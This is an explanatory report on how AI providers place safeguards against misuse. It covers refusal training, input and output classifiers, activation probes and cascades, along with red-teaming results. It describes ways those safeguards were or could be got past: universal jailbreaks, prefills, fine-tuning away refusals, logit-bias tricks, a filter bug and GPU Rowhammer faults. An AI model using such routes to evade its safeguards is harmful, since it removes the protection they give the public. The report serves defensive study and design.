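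The output filter needed special treatment because each training label describes a complete answer, while the filter has to judge an incomplete one. Let y be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let p_t be the filter's score after token t. Training minimises

λL_text + Σ_t BCE(y, p_t),

where BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is large when a score is far from the correct label. L_text measures how poorly the filter predicts the text itself, and including it keeps training stable. As training went on, the researchers gradually replaced p_t with the highest score so far. This matches how the filter works in practice, since one high score ends the answer and later low scores can't bring it back.

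### The 2025 red-teaming programme

Anthropic tested an early version through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 of those invited actively took part. The goal was to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most harmful questions on a subject. Participants had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and could earn up to $15,000 per report. The researchers described the system's design to them. For most of the programme, participants could also revise a submission once after hearing which answers had passed.

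A language model scored each answer against a list of key points taken from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average for the model without safeguards.

Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports received a passing grade on all ten questions, though nine did on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six in all their reports combined.

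The participants probably obtained less than their passing answers suggest. Some of the best reports contained very long answers that earned points for technical detail but were little use to someone building a weapon. But the rewards were modest compared with a serious attacker's resources, and participants were paid for half the detail, so they had little reason to look for more.

One reported attack seemed to succeed on every question. The output filter had correctly flagged the harmful text, but it relied on a lower layer of software to stop the answer, and a mistake in that layer let through up to 128 more tokens. Anthropic would not have found the mistake by testing the filter alone.

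The early version was also unusable as a product, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service.

### Attack success with and without the filters

Sharma and colleagues tested a random tenth of the participants' prompts on systems with different safeguards. The attack success rate was about 16% on a model with no refusal training and 14% on one with refusal training. Adding the input filter lowered it to 2%, and adding the output filter as well lowered it to 0.5%. The first two rates are low probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the filters that even an unprotected model often left out the points the judge checked for.

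The researchers then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. They greatly expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for the filters. In an automated test with jailbreaks unlike those in the training data, attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and less than 5% with them. The rate without filters was much higher than in the other test partly because the researchers had removed jailbreaks that failed even on an unprotected model.

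This version raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. That was much better than refusing 44% of traffic, but nobody had spent thousands of hours attacking this version, so the 2025 programme is only indirect evidence of how well it would resist attacks.

### Reading the question and answer together

The first system's output filter didn't see the question, and attackers learned to obtain answers that looked harmless without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the question as the model writes. It took about 50% more compute to run than the pair it replaced.

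Getting past the old filters could also make the model less useful. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. This loss of ability limits what attackers gain, but that protection may not last. According to PulseAugur's summary, *Advanced jailbreaks show minimal capability loss in frontier AI models*, a later paper by Zhu, Wang and colleagues found that sophisticated jailbreaks only slightly reduced the strongest models' abilities.

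To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues next arranged two classifiers in a cascade. A small one reads every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a larger one for a decision. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because an alarm leads only to a second check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this approach to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, which used a quick first check to discard most candidates.

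In Anthropic's cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed about 10% of traffic to it. The cascade therefore used about 43% (1/3 + 1/10) of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. With a newer model and other software improvements, the whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier.

### Why a probe is cheaper than a second model

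A probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier, which has to process the conversation through its own weights. The probe reuses activations that the main model has already calculated and adds only one multiplication and one addition for each. In one research example, a probe that reads every block of a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

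Training a probe to judge unfinished answers raises a problem. Suppose two answers share a harmless opening, but only one becomes harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe's score for the shared opening towards 50%, even though nothing in it is dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave each token's error a weight of

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_k exp(z̄_k / τ),

where z̄_t is the probe's raw score, averaged over 16 tokens, and τ controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores. A low score on the harmless opening now has almost no weight, so training doesn't push it up. A high score in a harmless answer has a large weight, so training pushes it down hard. The averaging prevents a single odd token from stopping an answer.

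On about 7,000 saved jailbreak attempts, a probe reading every block of Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4%, nearly matching a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the two worked better than either alone. Their mistakes overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, perhaps because the probe can use information that isn't in the text.

Other studies differ on how accurate probes are. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes them as less accurate on their own than classifiers built from language models, but in preliminary tests in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) they beat much larger models. Those larger models were only prompted for the task, not trained for it, which makes them easier to beat, but the probes also beat some smaller models built as safety classifiers. The 2026 paper also notes that checking every token is practical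 only if the provider builds the probe into the software that runs the model.

Anthropic's final system uses a probe to monitor every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to the Haiku classifier. For those conversations, the final score is

0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

The table compares the four systems. A serious break is an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

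| System | Cost relative to the first | Serious breaks | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier in a cascade | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost figures are relative to the cost of the older filters, not the cost of running the model. If those filters added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as the ones in the 2025 paper did, the final system would add a little under 1%.

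The saving is much clearer than the gain in security. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four serious breaks, so finding only one could easily be luck. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. Still, all three newer systems had a lower rate than the first, and no participant found a jailbreak that got the final one to answer all eight questions, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of trying.

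The paper compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but its own version of the older filters refused only 0.073% of requests. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came before the new design. The cascade without a probe refused slightly fewer requests than the final system, so the probe's main benefit was that it needed little compute.

### Filters on a fine-tuned model

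A fine-tuning customer can change the model's weights but not those of a separate classifier, so the classifier works as before even if the model has stopped refusing. Both Anthropic papers tested the filters on the company's own versions of Claude, so the evidence for fine-tuned models is indirect. The 2025 comparison is still encouraging, because refusal training lowered the attack success rate by only 2 percentage points, while the filters removed nearly all the rest.

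A probe is less independent because it reads activations that the customer's training may have changed. A weighted sum that worked on the original model may work less well on the new one. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable* found that the signal for harm survived benign fine-tuning, but a provider may still have to retrain the probe to read it. In a cascade, the classifier sees only the conversations that the probe passes on, so it can't catch harmful ones that the probe misses. A provider that offers fine-tuning could test the probe on each customer's model, or send all conversations with fine-tuned models straight to the separate classifier.

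Filters and probes also work only when the model's outputs or internal activations are in a form they can read. A customer can't edit them or switch them off, but may still be able to evade them by changing that form. Someone who downloads the model can run it without them.

The provider also has to run filters and probes on every route to the model. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, fine-tuning services and interfaces that lack some safeguards may create weaknesses that are hard to fix.

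### The effort needed to defeat strong safeguards

The institute measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. The experts needed 10 minutes and a publicly known technique to jailbreak the first system, but more than 7 hours and a new technique for the second, about 40 times as much effort. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

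Experts at the UK AI Security Institute have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested. No participant in Anthropic's reward programme found one for the cascade without a probe, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. The hours experts need to find a jailbreak are therefore a useful measure of how long safeguards delay attackers, but that number can fall quickly once somebody automates the work.

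Protection varies by subject. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who led the institute's study of fine-tuning services, put the time needed to break safeguards at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies often build filters for one subject and rely on refusal training for others. A more capable model isn't necessarily better protected. In one of the institute's comparisons, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack.

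More recent tests show an equally wide range between companies. FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's July tests found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000, while the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300.

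Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, it reported 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon on requests for help with chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 of them would have about a 50% chance of at least one success on the first model and 95% on the second. A provider can make repeated attempts harder by closing accounts that keep triggering its filters, whereas a model's refusal leaves the account open.

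### The cost to biologists and security researchers

A filter with a low average refusal rate can still refuse a small group of users often. If a filter refuses 0.05% of all requests, and all of those refusals fall on the 1% of requests that concern biology or chemistry, it refuses 5% of the requests in those fields, which is enough to disrupt a scientist's work. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals rose more for questions about chemistry than for ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which is another reason to have a second classifier check the requests it flags.

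Security work is even harder to separate from misuse. Someone repairing a program and someone planning to break into it may both ask a model to find the program's flaws, and the text of the request may not show which of them is asking. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* describes the boundary between permitted defence and prohibited attack as "often highly nuanced", and Anthropic calls the field particularly challenging for safeguards. The UK institute suggests that subjects with fewer legitimate uses may be easier to protect without harming honest users. This may partly explain why protection against biological misuse has improved faster.

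A provider can reduce this burden by checking who the user is. Anthropic gives trusted organisations access to Claude Mythos, a version of Fable 5 without its safeguards, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. Such access helps a large security company more than an independent researcher or a student, who may have an equally good reason to ask but no organisation to vouch for them.

When a filter fails, honest users can also lose access to the model. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the US government restricted the model because of a jailbreak that affected its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic addressed the problem, but public access did not return until 1 July.

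## How to choose the layer for a control

A control works only while the layers beneath it behave as its designers expected. The table compares the cases in which that expectation failed.

| Safeguard | What it assumed | What broke the assumption | Remedy | Cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, with a fine-tuning service | The weights stay as training left them | Customers can retrain the model | Audit each job and test the result, or close the service | False alarms for honest customers, or no custom models |
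| Refusal training, with an API | The model writes its own first words | Callers can prefill the answer | Reject prefills | Developers lose a simple way to fix the format or resume an answer |
| Secrecy of the model's details, and filters that read only text | Only the text carries information out | Callers can read token probabilities and bias the choice of token | Return fewer probabilities and keep them separate from bias | Some classification programs stop working |
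| Refusal training, on a steered model | Activations pass between blocks unaltered | The provider adds a vector for another purpose | Include harmful requests when building the vector, and retest | More testing after every change |
| Refusals and filters, on an open-weight model | The developer's weights and software are the ones in use | Anyone can edit the weights and leave out the filters | Filter the training data, or withhold the weights | A less knowledgeable model, or the loss of open access |
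| The provider's output filter | The software beneath it stops a flagged answer at once | A mistake in that software let more text through | Correct the mistake and test the whole system | Engineering time |

### Changing, reading and accidental damage

When an attacker fine-tunes a model, edits its weights or prefills its answer, a defender can look for the change or test its effects. Reading token probabilities doesn't change the model, so testing the model afterwards would not reveal the attack. The defender has to limit what the API returns or monitor the pattern of requests instead.

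Monitoring requests is difficult. Carlini and colleagues considered limiting the number of biased requests a caller could make for each prompt. The provider would have to record every query and, because an attacker can open several accounts, pool the records across customers, which creates a privacy risk. The researchers also considered software to detect suspicious patterns of queries, but noted that attackers can often defeat existing detectors.

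Some of the damage is accidental. A customer who fine-tunes a model on maths problems, or a provider that steers one towards JSON, may weaken its refusals without meaning to. They have no reason to hide the damage, so an ordinary safety test before and after the change will often reveal it. The same test is much less effective against a customer who has trained the model to misbehave only when it sees a secret trigger. Accidental damage still needs repair, because anyone who can send the model a prompt may be able to exploit it.

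### The case for a low layer

Putting a control in a lower layer leaves fewer layers beneath it from which an attacker can bypass it. METU OpenCourseWare's *Operating System Security and Secure Programming* gives two more reasons to put security in a low layer: designers may be able to evaluate it to a higher level of assurance, and a mechanism in the core of the system slows the system down less.

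The textbook chapter *Access Control* describes four levels at which a computer controls access. The processor restricts which memory addresses a program can use, the operating system protects files, middleware such as a database enforces its own rules, and the application adds the most detailed rules. The controls become more complex and less reliable from the processor up to the application.

Complexity matters because programmers make mistakes at a fairly steady rate. CS 161's *Security Principles*, from a computer security course at the University of California, Berkeley, puts the industry's usual rate at one to five defects per thousand lines of code. At that rate, 1,000 lines of code probably contain no more than five defects, while 100,000 lines may contain 500. The course therefore advises designers to keep the trusted computing base, the part of a system that must work correctly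 for the system to be secure, as small as possible. They should also make sure that nobody can bypass or tamper with it.

A check that rejects prefills fits this advice well because it takes a few lines of ordinary software and doesn't have to judge whether a request is harmful. Probes illustrate the saving in overhead, since they use little compute.

In a language model, a lower layer isn't necessarily a simpler one. Engineers can test a processor's memory protection against a written specification, but nobody has one for the billions of weights that produce a refusal. A defence trained into the weights is therefore very hard to verify, even though it is low in the system. TAR, for example, was less reliable against kinds of fine-tuning that its developers had not simulated. Ease of verification is therefore a much stronger argument for simple software around the model than for defences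 deep inside it.

### The end-to-end argument

The classic argument for placing a control at a high layer comes from computer networks. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) considers a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The disk may return faulty data, the software may make a mistake while copying, the memory may have a brief error, the network may lose or change part of the file, and either computer may crash.

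A network that guaranteed perfect delivery would remove only one of the threats, so the program would still need its own check. It can store a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents, with the original. After the transfer, the receiving computer reads the copy back from its own disk, recalculates the checksum and sends the result to the first computer for comparison. If the checksums differ, the program repeats the transfer. This catches errors from every source, including the network, so a network guarantee would only make retries less frequent.

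Saltzer and colleagues concluded that some functions can be complete and correct "only with the knowledge and help of the application". In their example, a network at their own university, MIT, checked every packet of data as it travelled between gateway computers but did not protect data inside a gateway. Programmers assumed that the checks made transmission reliable. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, which corrupted parts of an operating system's source code. The owners had to compare their files with old printouts by hand.

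A low layer also often can't recognise harm. A single token or set of logits rarely shows what an answer is for. Anthropic's first output filter read whole answers but still missed some harmful ones that looked harmless without the question, so its successor reads both. Even a full conversation may not be enough if the harmful pattern spans many conversations, or if the same request could come from a security engineer or a thief. *Access Control* gives a similar example from banking, where call-centre staff can't access a customer's account until the customer has answered security questions. A processor that controls only memory addresses can't express that rule.

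Low-level measures are still useful. If a network loses one message in every 100, a file sent as 100 messages arrives complete only 37% of the time, and one sent as 1,000 messages almost never does. Resending individual messages therefore saves a lot of work, even though the final checksum determines whether the copy is good. Anthropic's cascade divides the work similarly, but its final classifier checks only what the probe sends it, whereas the final checksum covers every file.

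Saltzer and colleagues called their argument "not an absolute rule, but rather a guideline", because the designer first has to identify the ends. In a live phone call, the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a lost word, so the network should deliver the sound without delay, even if it is slightly damaged. Someone listening to a recorded message can't ask, and accuracy matters more than speed.

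When a request is harmful, one of the ends is the attacker. In the file transfer, both computers work toward a correct copy, but a person asking for help with a weapon wants the harmful answer to arrive. In *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, Moors stresses trust as a criterion for where to put a function. The original paper says that applications should encrypt their own data, but that a network may also encrypt everything automatically so that a misbehaving user can't deliberately send readable secrets outside. That control sits below the user because the designer doesn't trust the user. For a language model, the equivalent of the trusted end is the last point the provider controls before the answer leaves.

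### Why "always go lower" fails

When a safeguard fails because someone reached the layer beneath it, moving the safeguard to a lower layer sometimes helps. There are several reasons this doesn't work as a general rule.

A lower layer may not contain the information needed to judge harm. For example, a company can't read a customer's steering vector the way it can read a training file. It also can't tell from the logits which tokens might carry a secret, so it is better for the application, at the top layer, to keep the secret out of the model's context.

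A defence at a low layer may also block only one route of attack. SEAM, for instance, was designed to resist retraining and did little against direct edits to the weights. The strongest remedy for prefills controls access to a low layer from near the top of the stack, where the provider's software rejects the request before it reaches the model.

Placing a control at a lower layer works best when the user controls all the layers above it, as someone with an open-weight model does. Filtering the training data is then one of the few options left.

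The provider should judge harm at a layer that holds enough information, then block or monitor every route by which a user could act beneath that layer. This is better than the rule "always go lower", which treats where to judge harm and which routes to control as one decision. Controlling every route applies the security principle of complete mediation to a language model.

### Five questions for a defender

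A defender can turn this rule into five questions about a particular user and a particular control.

1. What is the lowest layer this user can reach?
2. Can the provider remove that access?
3. Does the chosen layer hold the information needed to judge harm?
4. Who can repair the control after release?
5. What do legitimate users lose?

The answer to the first question should include layers the user can only read, and every route to the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists six routes to Fable 5.2: Anthropic's own API and five services on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. A check on one route protects little if another route lacks it.

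Verifying that access has been removed is usually easier than judging how people use it, but providers may not recognise a feature as a risk. Carlini and colleagues combined two harmless-looking settings in their attack, and urged developers to consider how small design decisions affect the security of the whole product. Leaving a feature out is also easier than withdrawing it once customers depend on it.

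Repair can be slow even when the provider runs the control. Anthropic updated its biology classifier for the Fable models in its own products on 6 August 2026, but four cloud services were due to receive the update later, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A provider can also withdraw a flawed model. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but allows a shorter period when safety requires it.

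#### A chat product

A chat user can write messages and read answers, and the provider can remove little of that access without ending the service. The provider should therefore put its main controls in the upper layers, where it can check the question, the answer and the account's history. It can repair these controls at any time. It also has to test its own changes to the lower layers, because a steering vector that weakens refusals does so for every user.

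The main drawback is for people whose honest work resembles misuse. On Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic blocks a large fraction of the biology requests that could serve either research or weapons, and it doesn't recommend either model for professional biology research or drug development. Its checks also cover files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user didn't write may trigger a block.

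The provider can reduce this harm by giving a weaker answer instead of none. When a classifier blocks a request to one of these models, the chat service normally tells the user and sends the request to an Opus model, which is less capable and has its own safeguards. This suits a control that makes many mistakes, because an honest user still has a good chance of getting help. But the less capable model must be safe enough for these requests, since a large share of them will come from people the classifier was right to stop.

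#### An API with fine-tuning

A fine-tuning customer can change the weights, though only through training examples, and may also be able to write prefills, bias token selection and read token probabilities. The provider can remove several of these kinds of access without ending the service. Fable 5.2 rejects prefills, some values of the sampling settings, and requests that force the model to use a tool. Anthropic presents these restrictions as compatibility changes in a developer guide, but they also reduce the number of layers a caller can influence.

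Closing the fine-tuning service removes the route to the weights. OpenAI gave no safety reason in its notice of the closure, so the notice isn't evidence that the company judged the risk unmanageable. Customers lose the benefits of fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) describes developers customising models to get faster answers, greater accuracy and lower costs.

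A provider that keeps the service needs controls that check more than individual training examples. It can audit the whole training job, test the finished model, and run a separate classifier on the questions and answers. The classifier is especially valuable because the customer's training doesn't affect it, and the provider can update it after the customer's model is in use.

To compare many conversations, a provider also has to store them. Customers must accept 30-day data retention to use Fable 5.2, and organisations that have arranged for Anthropic to keep no data can't use it without express permission. A hospital may have good reasons to refuse data retention. The provider has to weigh the confidentiality of honest customers against its ability to detect an attack spread over many harmless-looking requests.

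#### A downloadable model

Anyone who holds a model's weights can reach every layer of the system, and the developer can prevent this only by not publishing the weights. The conversation is still the best source of information about harm, but no one the developer trusts can read it.

The developer's useful controls therefore come before release. It can filter the training data and measure how much the model helps a well-funded attacker who has removed its refusals. If the model proves too dangerous, the developer can keep the weights private and offer access through an API, which turns the problem into one of the previous two cases. Nobody can repair a published copy, so the developer should demand stronger evidence of safety before publishing the weights than it would for a product it can update later.

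The harm to legitimate users depends on which option the developer chooses. Filtering removes knowledge from a vaccine researcher's copy as well as from a criminal's. Withholding the weights denies everyone the privacy and independence of running their own model. If a model adds little to an attacker's abilities, neither restriction may be justified.

### Defence in depth

Few of these controls are reliable enough to use alone. Defence in depth means layering several, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them. Suppose refusal training and an output filter each stop 90% of harmful attempts. If their failures are independent, only 1% of attempts get past both (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). But if one kind of access disables both controls, as downloading the weights does, every attempt gets through.

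Most real cases fall between these extremes. For two controls A and B,

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

Suppose controls A and B each miss 10% of attacks. If B misses half of the attacks that get past A, 5% get past both, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. Testing A and B separately would not reveal this, so the tester has to take the attacks that got past one control and try them on the other.

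Now suppose that 5% of attempts come from people with access that disables both controls, while the rest face both as intended. The share that succeeds is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595,

or about 6%, and most of the successes come from the small group with deeper access. A third independent control that also stops 90% but fails to the same access would lower the total only to 5.1%. If the third control still worked against that group, the total would fall to 0.6%.

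In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) show why correlated failures matter by imagining ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, using all ten is no safer than using one. Dung and Mai also compare seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven general ways such techniques might fail, and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these failure modes. Their analysis is theoretical, and they do not measure the correlation.

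Dung and Mai infer that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different circumstances. Suppose a provider has a control that misses 10% of attacks and wants to add a second. If the second misses only 5% of attacks, but the first also misses all of those, 5% still get through. If the second instead misses 20%, independently of the first, only 2% get through.

Providers can easily create shared failures by using related models for several jobs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) examines software that AI systems write, defend and test. If all three systems are based on the same kind of model, the one that tests the software may miss the flaws that the one that writes it tends to introduce. The paper cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as they grow more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. The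 same concern applies when a provider uses versions of one model to answer requests, generate training data for the filter, run the filter and score the tests. The provider should at least have people, or an unrelated model, check a sample of the results.

How a provider combines controls also affects honest users. CS 161 describes two ways to combine two detectors. Suppose each detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest requests, and their errors are independent.

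| Rule | Attacks missed | Honest requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Block if either detector flags the request | 1% | about 2% |
| Block only if both flag it | 19% | 0.01% |

A cascade blocks a conversation only if every stage flags it, so the first stage has to flag even mildly suspicious conversations. When any single detector can block a conversation, each added detector catches more attacks but also blocks more honest people. Adding defenses also has diminishing returns. CS 161 gives the example of a castle with 100 walls, which gains little from another wall, and no number of walls will stop siege cannons.

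Controls outside the AI system are less likely to fail along with it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that defence in depth for general-purpose AI will include controls on the broader ecosystem, such as equipment and reagents. A person who has removed a model's refusals still has to buy materials. The report also cautions that defence in depth is unlikely to be enough by itself, because it focuses on preventing accidents and malfunctions. An attacker can deliberately look for the one kind of access that disables every layer.

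### Testing with the deepest access

CS 161 advises designers to judge a system by its worst plausible security failure, under assumptions that favour the attacker. For a language model, this means giving testers the deepest access that any real user has. Some testers should fine-tune the model if the provider sells fine-tuning, and some should use prefills if any cloud service accepts them. Shallower tests can be badly misleading. Coalson and Hong trained a version of Llama 3 8B that resisted prompt attacks but not prefills.

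Deep access also lets a provider test whether its controls are independent. It can remove the refusals from an internal copy of the model, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss, and then measure how many attempts the filters stop on their own. Stopping most of them would be evidence that the system can lose one layer and stay protected, while stopping almost none would show that the protection depended on the model's refusals.

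However, the test should match the product. Giving outsiders the weights of a closed chat model would usefully measure the danger from a thief or a dishonest employee, but it would greatly overstate what a chat user can do. The deepest test also shouldn't replace the others, because someone who has the weights can still type a prompt. TAR's threat model, for instance, left out jailbreaks.

### Where to stop

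The layers beneath the weights include the hardware that stores them. A running model is stored in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that performs most AI calculations. This memory holds each bit as an electric charge, and repeatedly accessing one row of memory cells can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows. Attackers can deliberately cause this fault, which is called Rowhammer.

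*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first such attack on GPU memory, using an Nvidia A6000. When two customers took turns using the GPU, one could tamper with the other's data. Changing a single bit cut a neural network's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. One bit can matter this much because, in a common 16-bit number format, changing one particular bit turns 0.5 into 32,768.

Checking the model's file on disk would not reveal the damage, because the stored copy would still be correct. MIT's network had the same gap when it checked data between gateways but not inside them. As an end-to-end check, the operator could regularly send the running model questions with known answers and reload the weights if its accuracy dropped. Saltzer and colleagues noted that a bank's audits similarly uncover both low-level database faults and withdrawals from the wrong account. A few test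 questions could still miss a subtler change.

Nvidia's remedy in 2025 was in hardware. The company urged customers to turn on error correction, which stores extra bits so that the GPU can detect and repair some changes (The Hacker News, 2025). According to Lin and colleagues, error correction could slow a model's work on the A6000 by up to 10%.

Nvidia's recommended remedy for Rowhammer, error correction, lasted about a year. In August 2026, a University of Toronto team that included Lin, Qu and Saileshwar published GPUThor, an attack that works on four Nvidia workstation cards even with error correction on. The attack can give an ordinary program full control of the host computer, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026). The researchers also recorded two errors that the hardware silently "repaired" to the wrong value.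 Nvidia now advises customers to combine error correction with a feature that restricts which parts of the computer's memory a device can reach, to monitor error reports, and to limit untrusted programs. OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research, warns that updating the GPU's software doesn't fully solve the problem, and the researchers say a complete fix needs new hardware.

The same five questions help a defender decide how many layers down to go, since not every system has to be examined down to its electric charges. If a company serves a model from its own machines, chat users can't run programs on its GPUs, so they lack the access this attack requires. A cloud company that shares one GPU among several customers gives them that access. It can follow the researchers' advice and stop sharing GPUs between customers who don't trust each other, but customers will pay more for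 a whole GPU.

Cost also limits which controls are practical. CS 161 compares security to buying a safe. A safe that resists common tools for 15 minutes costs about $3,000, while one that withstands an hour of attack with a cutting torch and a small amount of explosive may cost more than $50,000. The right choice depends on what is inside and whether the thief has an easier way in. Someone who wants harmful answers can download an open-weight model whose refusals somebody else has already removed, which is far easier than corrupting a provider's memory. A hospital that relies on a model's accuracy and rents time on a shared GPU has much more reason to worry about the hardware.
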